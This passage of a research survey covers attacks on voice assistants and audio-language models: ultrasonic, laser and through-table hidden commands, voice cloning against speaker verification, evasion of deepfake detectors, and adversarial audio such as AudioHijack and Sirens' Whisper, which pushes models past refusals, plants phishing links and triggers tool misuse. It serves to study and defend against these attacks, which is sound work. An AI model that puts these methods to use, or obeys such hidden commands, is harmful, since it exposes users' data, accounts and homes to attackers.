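Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic commands on 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems. They counted a command as successful only if the recogniser got every word right. Nearly all the devices were vulnerable, but the maximum distance varied widely:

| Device | Waking the assistant | Giving a command once it is awake |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
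| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Never succeeded |
| Audi Q3 | Not applicable | 10 cm |

The iPhones all ran Siri, so the large differences between them probably come mainly from their microphones and circuits. Zhang and colleagues also measured these distances under conditions that favour the attacker, using laboratory equipment in a fairly quiet room and aiming at whichever microphone on the device responded best. A portable transmitter built around a phone worked from 2 cm away, or 27 cm with an amplifier. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels but only 30% of the time at street noise levels.

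In the same year, Song and Mittal reported a success rate of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

Playing the ultrasound louder extends the range. Because the microphone squares the signal, doubling its strength makes the recovered speech four times as strong. But loudspeakers have the same flaw, so at high power the attacker's speaker starts to produce the command audibly. An attacker can avoid this by splitting the signal across many speakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives a range of up to 7.6 metres for such an array.

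Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid a small vibrating device under a table and sent commands through the tabletop to phones lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phone models. To check that the sound wasn't travelling through the air, they blocked one phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. An airborne ultrasonic attack then failed, but the one through the table still worked.

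Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a 9-metre strip of aluminium, the longest they could buy, and a phone at the far end recognised the command every time. Fibreboard limited the range to about 50 cm, and a plastic table blocked the attack completely. The two phones that resisted had curved backs. One of them still resisted when it ran the same operating system as a vulnerable phone, so the phone's body was probably responsible. The researchers couldn't reach the microphones of an Amazon Echo or a Google Home through the table.

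Background noise affected this attack less than it affected airborne attacks. At the noise level of a busy restaurant, a Google Pixel still recognised "read my message" 80% of the time.

Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table to pick up the assistant's replies. They first had the assistant turn its volume down so low that, in a quiet room, its voice faded into the background about 25 cm away. The attacker could then have the phone read out a passcode from a text message, or call a contact and hold a conversation in a synthetic voice. In a very small test, five volunteers who weren't looking at their screens noticed nothing.

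### Commands sent by laser

Sugawara and colleagues discovered that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. If a laser's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, so does the microphone's output. To learn why, they opened one microphone and found that light on its chip directly created an electrical signal. That signal disappeared after they covered the chip with opaque resin, but light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that sound normally moves, still produced one. They think the light makes the diaphragm vibrate.

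*Light Commands* tested 17 devices with voice commands sent by laser, and all were vulnerable. A device counted as vulnerable only if it recognised the test commands three times in a row. A 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, could control a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones needed a stronger beam and had to be within 5 to 10 metres. Recognition could also fail abruptly as distance increased. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

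The attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit a tiny opening. Sugawara and colleagues did this outside a laboratory corridor by aiming a beam from a bell tower, through a closed double-glazed window, at a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away. A wider beam was easier to aim but worked only up to about 10 metres.

The owner might see the spot of light, notice the indicator on the device or hear its reply. An attacker could have the device lower its volume first. The attacker could also use invisible infrared light, though Sugawara and colleagues tested infrared only at 30 cm. They made their findings public in November 2019, after informing Google, Amazon, Apple and other manufacturers. Their results don't show whether current devices still respond this way.

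### When the assistant's own speaker gives the command

Esposito and colleagues found that Amazon Echo devices accepted commands from audio they were playing themselves, so an attacker didn't need a laser or a hidden transmitter. The attacker could control many Echoes at once by publishing a voice app that streams a radio station and tricking people into opening it. Or the attacker could pair a phone with one Echo by Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and reconnect days later.

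The Echo lowered its playback volume when it detected the wake word, so the rest of the command was quieter and harder to recognise. Esposito and colleagues found a flaw that kept the volume up, which doubled the recognition rate on average. They report that 99% of commands worked when they used this flaw and a second one. But the volume flaw worked only over Bluetooth, so the 99% figure does not apply to the remote attack by radio.

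The commands could control appliances, buy products, change calendar entries and make calls. In trials in three homes, the attack usually continued without the residents noticing. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity.

The second flaw let a malicious app stay open silently for more than an hour instead of the usual eight seconds. The attacker could open the app with a self-issued command and then wait for the owner to speak. The owner would think they were talking to Alexa, but the app would receive their requests and could answer them or ask for a password.

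People may also open a malicious app by mistake. Suppose a railway has a voice app called "Train Times" and an attacker publishes one called "Train Thymes". The names sound identical, so the assistant may open the wrong one. Sugawara and colleagues describe earlier attacks like this, called skill squatting, which exploited words that speech recognisers regularly confuse. Microphone defences can't help because the owner gives the command and there is no hidden sound to detect.

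The app store can reject confusing names and check what apps do, but a single check before publication isn't enough. Esposito and colleagues point out that Alexa apps ran on their developers' servers, so a developer could pass Amazon's review with a harmless app and add malicious functions later. Users also didn't have to install these apps, so they had fewer chances to notice they had the wrong one.

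### Near-ultrasound and language models

Ordinary speakers can't play most ultrasound well. Xia, Chen and Xu therefore used frequencies between 16 and 20 kHz, which many phones and laptops can produce (*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, 2023). An attacker could put such a signal in an online clip and attack the assistant on the device playing it or on another device nearby. According to a UTSA announcement, *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), the targets include Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana.

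Short commands can survive some distortion, but a jailbreak or a detailed instruction to a language model may take several sentences. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how devices and rooms distort near-ultrasonic speech (17 to 22 kHz) and altered the signal beforehand to compensate. They used ordinary speakers. The attacker in their scenario has one attempt and can't see inside the target model, but can prepare the wording on an open model.

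Ling and colleagues tested the method with forbidden requests. They counted how often the models didn't refuse and scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The table shows their best result for each model.

| Model | Input | Not refused | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 94% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 78% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 78% | 74.0% |
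| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 98% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 58% | 50.3% |

The 94% that Ling and colleagues highlight in their summary comes from a text model working from a transcript. It shows that a transcriber could transcribe the hidden speech, but it does not measure the weaknesses of audio-language models. For the three transcript-based models, the table gives the best result from four versions of the attack, each prepared on a different open model. On DeepSeek, the other three versions succeeded 56% to 74% of the time.

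Ling and colleagues' attack overcame refusals mostly through the wording of its prompts. When they removed the fixed template from the prompts, the share of requests that Grok-4 didn't refuse fell from 78% to 17.8%. An older jailbreak method, Auto-DAN, reached 82% on this model, slightly better than the full prompts. The hidden channel is the new part of the attack, and it could carry other instructions as well.

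The channel was fairly robust. On Grok-4, the rate fell only from 78% at 1 metre to 76% at 4 metres, and it stayed between 72% and 78% with recorded office, park, restaurant and street noise at 50 or 60 decibels. Placing the speaker at a right angle to the microphone reduced the rate to 70%. The rate was 78% with either an iPhone 14 Pro or a separate microphone, and 68% with a Redmi Note 12. The iPhone dates from 2022, so the old weakness has persisted through several generations of phones.

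These tests don't show how often an attacker could make someone else's assistant perform a harmful action. An attacker gains little from making a stranger's phone produce forbidden text, especially if the phone reads the answer aloud. A hidden command to send a message or open a door would be more useful. Ling and colleagues argue that their channel could deliver such a command, but they didn't measure these actions.

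They also tested whether people could hear the signal. Thirty-two volunteers sat about a metre from a speaker and tried to tell background sound with the hidden signal from the same sound without it. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the volunteers were all between 21 and 63 years old. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them, so a child in the room might notice the signal.

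### Which defences work for which channel?

The most direct protection against ultrasound is a microphone that doesn't respond to it. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their attack almost completely, as evidence that it's possible. They also proposed detecting the ultrasound before the filter and subtracting the speech it carries, but didn't build a circuit to do this.

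A stronger filter after the microphone doesn't stop the attack. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the iPhone 14 Pro removed near-ultrasound from its recordings and the Redmi Note 12 kept it, yet the attack worked better on the iPhone. The hidden speech is already at normal frequencies when it reaches the filter, so the filter only removes near-ultrasound that a detector could have used as evidence.

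Vibrations are easier to block. A tablecloth with a soft, non-woven backing stopped Yan and colleagues' attack completely, but a thin polyester tablecloth and most phone cases hardly affected it. For lasers, the experiment with the opened microphone suggests that the diaphragm would need protection from light too, because covering the chip would remove only part of the response.

Software can look for traces the microphone leaves when it converts ultrasound into speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to spot differences in the 500 to 1,000 Hz range, and it correctly sorted all 14 test recordings, seven of them attacks. With so few recordings, a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Every recording also contained the same phrase, "Hey Siri", in a synthetic voice.

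The trace doesn't seem to appear in every attack. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in that frequency range for attacks sent through a table. They instead used unusual energy between 10 and 20 kHz to separate 54 attacks from normal speech. But some phones, including the Xiaomi Mi 5, discard those frequencies before the software can check them. Ling and colleagues had the same difficulty with a detector that compares the recovered speech with changes in the strength of the ultrasound, because only one of their three recording devices, the Redmi Note 12, kept enough of the ultrasound.

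An assistant with several microphones could check for a laser attack by comparing their recordings, since a voice in the room reaches every microphone but a narrow beam hits only one. Sugawara and colleagues aimed at a single microphone on devices that had several, and the commands still worked, so those devices evidently didn't make this comparison. An attacker might defeat it with a beam wide enough to cover the whole device, though this would shorten the attack's range. The comparison is also unlikely to stop ultrasound or self-issued commands, since these can reach all the microphones.

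A spoken PIN protects against unauthorized commands however they are delivered, provided that the attacker can't guess or overhear it. In Sugawara and colleagues' tests, Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to go to the phone app. Google Assistant left the PIN check to the makers of connected devices, and one popular smart lock set no limit on wrong guesses. A program that spoke one PIN every 13 seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. Some sensitive commands needed no PIN, so an attacker might be able to open the garage without one.

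Manufacturers can also limit what an assistant will do while a phone is locked. In March 2019, Google replaced the option to unlock a phone by voice with a setting that controls which personal information the Assistant gives out on the lock screen. Yan and colleagues found that their attack could still obtain personal information when that setting was on, and they say it often was. They recommend either turning the setting off and locking the phone with a PIN, password or pattern, or disabling the assistant on the lock screen.

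## Can an assistant tell who is speaking?

A voice assistant that reliably recognised its owner could ignore most of the hidden commands described above, because they usually come in a synthetic or unfamiliar voice. Some assistants check the speaker before carrying out certain requests. This check, called speaker verification, works fairly well against strangers talking in their own voices, but much less well against recordings and imitations of the owner.

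### From a voice to a decision

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modern voice verifier works. Developers train a network on many people's speech until it gives similar vectors to recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones to recordings of different people. A user enrols by speaking a few samples, from which the system computes and stores a reference vector. When somebody later claims to be that user, the system turns the new recording into a vector and measures its similarity to the stored one, often using cosine similarity, which attackers also use on images. It accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold.

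A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection turns away the owner, and a false acceptance lets in somebody else. Suppose a developer tests an assistant with 200 recordings of its owner and 1,000 of strangers, and gets these invented results:

| Threshold | Owner rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| 0.6 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
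| 0.7 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. At 0.6 both error rates are 5%, which is this verifier's equal error rate. Researchers like this figure because it sums up a system in one number, but a product doesn't have to use that threshold. A bank might choose 0.7, while a smart speaker that only uses voice recognition to pick a playlist could use 0.5.

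A verifier's error rate also depends on how the impostors speak. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe the fifth in a series of public contests in detecting fake speech. Their own verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% when impostors spoke in their own voices, and a much higher rate when impostors used synthetic speech.

### Recordings, clones and perturbations

In a replay attack, someone plays a recording of the owner saying the right words through a loudspeaker near the microphone. The recording contains the owner's real voice, so a verifier that compares only voices has no basis for rejecting it. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack of this kind to the 1990s. In a test from *BarrierBypass* (2023), a Google Home mini recognised its owner's replayed voice 80% of the time. A system can make replay harder by asking for a phrase chosen on the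 spot, which the attacker is unlikely to have recorded.

An attacker who has only recordings of someone's unrelated speech can cut them up and rejoin the pieces into commands. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) built commands from diphones, short stretches of sound that run from one speech sound into the next. When the recordings contained every diphone a command needed, Alexa correctly recognised 93.8% of the commands. The commands also still resembled the speaker's voice, though the 93.8% figure measures only recognition of the words.

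Voice cloning lets an attacker say anything in the owner's voice. The attacker needs samples of the owner's speech, and many people have published recordings of themselves in videos or podcasts. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs. Their verifier, set to accept only one stranger in 10,000, still accepted 43.1% of the clones made with RVC, 56.2% with GPT-SoVITS and 82.7% with Bert-VITS2.

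Hong and colleagues call the verifier commercial in their summary, but they trained it themselves from a published design, so the rates don't measure any company's product. They also gave each cloning program 20 minutes of the target's speech. GPT-SoVITS can work with two minutes or less, but an attacker with that little speech might do worse.

A perturbation aimed at the verifier is a small change to a recording that moves its vector towards the owner's. In principle, the recording can still sound like somebody else to a human listener. To compute the change, the attacker needs the verifier's weights, its scores, or a similar model to practise on. They also need a way to deliver the sound intact. A file sent over the internet can arrive almost unchanged, but playing it through a loudspeaker in a room and picking it up with a microphone can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. Müller, Kawa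 and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, note that making a perturbation survive this process takes specialised techniques.

Attackers can combine voice cloning with a filter computed to make a verifier more likely to accept the speech. Wang and colleagues ran some of their cloned speech through one such filter, Malacopula, and the attack that had been least effective against their verifier became more threatening.

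### What a matching voice unlocks

Assistants have differed in when they check who is speaking. According to *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), anyone could wake Alexa, which verified the speaker only for some private matters, such as emails and online purchases. Siri and Samsung's Bixby responded to their owner's voice, and clones made from one short sample never activated them in tests with ten volunteers.

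Alexa's voice check offered limited protection. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), synthetic versions of 14 people's voices passed it 62.2% of the time on average. At least two commands worked for every participant, and successful commands could open private emails, read calendar entries and request payments. In a few further tests, a different person's ordinary voice sometimes unlocked data that a voice profile was supposed to protect. *BarrierBypass* used a synthetic voice to ask an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home device for the user's name, and both accepted the voice as the owner's every time.

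These experiments predate 2025 and describe older systems, since both the assistants and the voice-cloning programs have changed. They still show why a voice match is better suited to choosing whose calendar to read than to approving a payment.

OpenAI trained its voice model not to identify speakers, mainly to protect privacy. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the deployed model correctly refused to name a speaker in 98% of test cases, up from 83% for an early version. It could still answer if the speaker's words gave away who they were. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the refusals were inconsistent, as the model tended to refuse one speaker-comparison test but answered another that was essentially the same. A developer therefore can't assume that a general audio-language model will check who is speaking, or that it will refuse to.

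### How detectors look for fake speech

A verifier judges whose voice is in a recording, and a separate spoofing detector judges whether the recording is genuine. Developers train the detector on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech. In many recent designs, a network already trained on a large amount of speech turns the recording into vectors, and another network computes a score from them.

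Many speech generators end with a vocoder, a component that produces the final waveform and can leave slight irregularities in it. A detector learns whichever traces best separate real speech from fake in its training examples. It doesn't learn a general model of the human voice, so it may miss fake speech from a new generator that leaves different traces.

ASVspoof 5 tested detectors on 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fake ones, made with 16 attacks that were absent from the training set. The fakes' makers had tuned them against stand-in verifiers and detectors. Two standard detectors that did well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29.12% and 36.04%. The best entry trained only on the organisers' data reached 8.61%, and the best one that could use outside data and pretrained networks reached 2.59%. In *ASVspoof 5*, a later review of the entries from 53 teams, Wang, Delgado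 and colleagues (2026) report that performance declined under adversarial attacks and when neural networks had compressed the audio.

An equal error rate assumes that somebody has found the right threshold by looking at the answers. The organisers also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance. They assumed that one recording in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. With P(reject) as the share of genuine recordings rejected and P(accept) as the share of fakes accepted, the cost, up to a constant factor, is

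1.9 × P(reject) + P(accept)

The 1.9 comes from multiplying the relative weight of a rejection, 1/10, by the ratio of genuine to fake recordings, 0.95/0.05. At the fixed threshold, the entry with the 2.59% error rate accepted every recording, including the fakes. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, a different scale from the one the threshold was set for. Adjusting the scale is routine, but a company would need suitable examples, and the adjustment might not work if real attacks differed from them.

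False alarms are also a problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and the detector misses 5% of the fakes and flags 5% of the genuine recordings. On average, it will flag 47.5 fakes and 47.5 genuine recordings, so half of its alarms will be false.

Companies now report much lower error rates. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), published by the company that makes the detector it describes, reports a rate of 0.14% on the ASVspoof 5 data. It also cites an academic leaderboard with rates between 0.38% and 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. But the speech generators used in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch speech from newer generators.

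### Why new generators cause trouble

Hong and colleagues trained a detector on speech from their three cloning programs. On new speakers cloned with the same programs, its equal error rate was 0.83%. On a test set with eight other speech generators, the rate was 24.84%. That set had 326 recordings, so chance could move the rate by about seven points either way, which is too little to explain the difference. Switching from Mandarin to English mattered much less, with rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two older test sets.

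*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) found a similar gap with many detectors. One had an error rate of 0.82% on a standard test from 2021. On each of three newer generators, the lowest error rate of any detector was between 24% and 31%. On two of those generators, many detectors had error rates above 60%, which is worse than guessing and means they tended to score the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings.

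Small changes to a familiar speech generator can also help an attacker. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that speech generated by its impersonation attack resisted a detector, and attributes this to a retrained vocoder. The detector had probably learned to recognise the traces that common, unmodified vocoders leave.

More varied training data helps. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on nine commercial speech services. On Qwen3 TTS, the most difficult example it highlights, the detector's accuracy was 87.32%, compared with 39.88% for an earlier detector. All 5,000 recordings from each service were synthetic, so accuracy here is the share of fakes caught. False alarms need a separate test, because a detector that called everything fake would score 100% on this one.

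Retraining on each new generator also has a drawback. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025), detectors at first missed voices generated from pictures of faces. Extra training fixed this quickly but often made them worse on other unfamiliar generators. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that the difficulty is structural, because generators, languages and recording conditions multiply faster than anyone can collect examples, and the statistical differences that detectors depend on shrink as synthetic speech improves. The better results from varied data suggest that developers can still improve detectors, though they don't refute this argument.

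### What a loudspeaker does to the evidence

The ASVspoof 5 recordings go to the detector as files, just as they would if someone posted them on social media or fed them directly into a phone line. An attacker in the room with a smart speaker has to play the cloned voice aloud, which can hide the traces a detector relies on.

Müller and colleagues played real and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. This raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%, almost entirely because the detector missed more synthetic speech. It caught every fake from one generator, XTTS v2, before playback but only 59.4% afterwards, while its accuracy on real speech fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%.

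They then retrained the detector with simulated versions of the same rooms and equipment, which lowered the error rate to about 11%. This favoured the defender, who would not normally know where an attacker will play the recording. Moderate added noise had little effect, so the echo and colouring of the sound probably matter more than noise. Louder noise, however, raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training with noisy examples brought it down to 2.55%.

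The detector in *AUDDT* (2025) was right only 8.7% of the time on one collection of played-back recordings. It also labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after software enhanced them, so a similar detector might lock out an owner whose phone cleans up the sound. *DeePen* (2025) got fake speech past both commercial and open-source detectors by slightly altering the audio, and retraining the detectors countered only some of these alterations.

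A replayed recording of the owner's real voice contains no synthetic speech, so a detector would have to recognise the effects of the loudspeaker and the room instead. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) included a replay task, and its results showed that these attacks are difficult to detect in real rooms. ASVspoof 5 had no replay task, so its low error rates do not measure how well detectors catch this attack.

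### When the assistant imitates the user

A model that produces speech directly can also copy a voice it has just heard. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that in rare cases the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. Someone could try to cause this on purpose by uploading a clip of another person and asking for a speech in that person's voice.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use a few preset voices, recorded with actors. It added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. This is easier than verifying a user because OpenAI knows in advance which voice to expect.

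In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation from the preset voice. The tests included other preset voices, human speech and cases where the model had copied a voice from its input. About 4% of the classifier's alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. OpenAI acknowledged that it might cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The card doesn't describe a test in which someone tried to produce a copied voice that would fool the classifier.

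OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-4o's successor in ChatGPT's voice mode. Testers checked the model without its surrounding safeguards for impersonation and speaker identification. OpenAI describes the model's behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default" and focused further work on other risks, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. The card gives no rate for unintended imitation, so readers can't tell how much rarer the problem has become since 2024.

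## How can altered audio take over a speech model?

An attacker can exploit the speech model itself by slightly altering a recording, so that people hear much the same song or conversation but the model produces words the attacker chose. The attacker finds the right change as they would for an image, using gradients to make the chosen output more likely. Other attacks exploit different parts of the system. Hidden commands in ultrasound or laser light exploit the microphone, and a cloned voice exploits the check on who is speaking.

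### Making a transcriber write a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser that is now outdated, write any sentence they wanted. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices a second and gives each slice a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To get text, it chooses a symbol for each slice, merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks. Different sequences can therefore produce the same word. If "-" is the blank, three slices can spell "no" in five ways: nno, noo, no-, -no and n-o. The probability of a phrase is a sum over all such sequences:

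p(phrase) = Σ p(s₁) × p(s₂) × p(s₃) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the symbols of one sequence, and the sum covers every sequence that reduces to the phrase. The attacker looks for the quietest change that makes DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and altered the audio so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text model, would transcribe it as each of those sentences. The transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly in every case. On average, the peak amplitude of the change was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's (31 decibels lower), though for some changes it was around a sixth. The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music, which contained no speech, as sentences, but this took a louder change of about a tenth of the music's amplitude. It could also make DeepSpeech output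 nothing when somebody was talking.

Carlini and Wagner had DeepSpeech's weights and gave it the altered files directly. They didn't test whether the changes would survive playback through a loudspeaker.

### Commands in songs, and a sound that silences Whisper

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) accounted for loudspeaker and background noise by modelling both in its search for altered audio. The researchers hid commands in more than 200 songs. Kaldi, an open recogniser whose weights they had, recognised the commands in every song supplied as a file and in 96% of those played aloud. Some songs also worked on a commercial recogniser from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, although the researchers had no access to its model.

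Yuan and colleagues prioritised preserving the song, even if the recogniser then missed the command more often, because a song is long enough to repeat a short command many times. If each repetition independently had a 30% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 97% of the time. More than 200 people listened to the songs online and none identified a command, though they might still have noticed that something was wrong with the sound.

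Commercial assistants later became harder to attack in this way. In 2023, *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* tested several older attacks on Siri, Google Assistant and Bixby and found the assistants more resistant than earlier papers had suggested, especially to sound played through the air. Attacks that needed a model's weights did not work without them. An attacker can instead try to estimate the gradient by querying a commercial system, but this can take a thousand or more queries, and providers often limit how many one user can send.

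An attacker may only want to stop a speech model from transcribing what somebody says. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, stops writing when it produces an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found sounds that make Whisper produce this marker first, leaving the transcript empty. Each sound lasts 0.64 seconds, probably resembles static, and goes before the speech. The same sound works on nearly any recording, but each version of Whisper needs a different one. Across eight versions, the sounds produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the recordings in the main test, while random noise of the same length had no effect.

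The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For one version, the recordings it failed to silence averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for those it silenced, and Whisper still missed many of the words in the longer recordings. Raina and colleagues point out that people could use the sound to get hateful recordings past a moderation system, or to stop eavesdroppers from automatically transcribing private conversations. A developer who uses Whisper transcripts to screen audio for a voice model should treat an empty transcript as a possible attack.

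### What changes when the model answers?

A transcriber does the same job with every recording, so an attacker knows in advance what it will do with the sound. An audio-language model's answer also depends on the user's request, which makes the output harder to control. But that output is also more useful to the attacker, because once the model has written the attacker's sentence, it may act on it as if it came from the user, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed with LLaVA and PandaGPT. If the model can use tools, the sentence can be a command to send an email or download a file.

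The most thorough study of this threat is *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Their attack, AudioHijack, targets users who ask an assistant to work on a recording, for example to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music. The attacker has altered the recording and has the weights of the target model or a closely related one, but can't see or change the user's typed or spoken request.

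A user might upload an altered clip from the internet, or an attacker might join an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing and play the clip there. An agent that collects media from web pages and chat messages might process an altered recording without the user hearing it.

### Three obstacles for the attacker

In models that round sound to tokens, small changes to the waveform usually have no effect, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to alter the audio. Chen and colleagues got around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients.

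The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, which matters because the model divides its attention between the recording and the request. When an attack failed on a new request, the model had attended more to the request and less to the altered sound. Chen and colleagues therefore computed each recording with many sample requests and steered the model's attention towards the audio. On one model, recordings computed for a single request, without the steering, succeeded on new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the attack's aim, while those computed with many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

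The user may also hear the altered audio and notice the change. Controlling the model's whole answer takes a fairly large change, and ordinary added perturbations of that size sound like electronic noise. Chen and colleagues instead made the change sound like room echo.

AudioHijack's echo is part of the recording itself, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in the microphone. The attack also isn't ultrasonic, so a filter that removes very high frequencies would leave the echo in place.

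### How often AudioHijack worked

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models for six kinds of misbehaviour. The altered audio could make a model claim that it heard nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. They tried each recording on 100 requests they hadn't used to create it. They used three language models to judge whether the answer showed the intended misbehaviour, except in the tool tests, where the tested model had to issue a valid command with the right details.

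The main result is an average success rate of 79% to 96%, depending on the task. Both ends come from the tool tests, which covered only the three models that could use tools. The averages for the other five kinds of misbehaviour, tested on all 13 models, ranged from 84% to 94%.

SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two models that rely entirely on tokens have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary leaves the attacker too few sounds to choose from. That is plausible, but SpeechGPT is also older and differs from the other models in many ways. A smaller vocabulary would also discard details of speech that a useful assistant needs.

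In the tool tests, the attacker's web search succeeded in 91% to 100% of attempts and the file download in 78% to 100%. A harder task required the model to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. Ultravox-v5 completed both steps in 95% of attempts, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%, and Voxtral-Mini in 59%. The altered audio usually worked on Voxtral-Mini, which wrote the attacker's sentence in 89% of attempts, but the model often paused for the user's confirmation before sending the email, which stopped the attack.

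Most of the altered recordings were 15 seconds long. When Chen and colleagues placed 15 seconds of altered audio in a one-minute recording, the small model Gemma-3n replied that it heard nothing 97% of the time. In a ten-minute recording the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. An attacker who speaks only briefly in a long meeting could therefore affect the assistant, at least for this simple aim.

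### Would a listener notice?

Chen and colleagues call the altered audio imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures of sound quality and didn't test it on listeners. For speech, the signal was about 29 decibels stronger than the alteration, compared with 22 for a conventional perturbation. Their altered recordings scored 3.16 on a standard scale of speech quality, while conventionally altered ones scored 2.23.

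The comparison also leaves out the effect of adding echo, because Chen and colleagues measured each altered recording against a version of the original that already had natural echo added. The scores therefore show that the result is close to an ordinary recording with an echo, but someone who knows the original might still notice that it now seems to come from a different room. This may matter little in practice, because most users have never heard the original. The change is hardest to notice in music, because music often has an echo anyway.

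### Transfer to commercial models

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial models: Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. They had computed the recordings on open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Small has the same type of audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
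|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates overstate an attacker's chances with a new recording, because Chen and colleagues used only recordings that had already worked on the open models. Even with these recordings, Voxtral Small relayed the phishing link in only 14% of cases, probably because a link works only if every character is correct. An attack that makes the model refuse or claim it can't hear can succeed with many different wordings.

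The results for Voxtral Small are still higher than the work on image jailbreaks would suggest, since those images had little effect on other models, even those with the same encoder. However, the two attacks had different aims, and Voxtral Small comes from the same company as the model used to make the recordings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains weak, so their results don't show that AudioHijack would work on GPT-Live or Gemini, whose weights are secret.

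The researchers reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral. They tested the commercial models through APIs and didn't test phones, smart speakers or complete products, which may have further safeguards.

### Which defences caught it?

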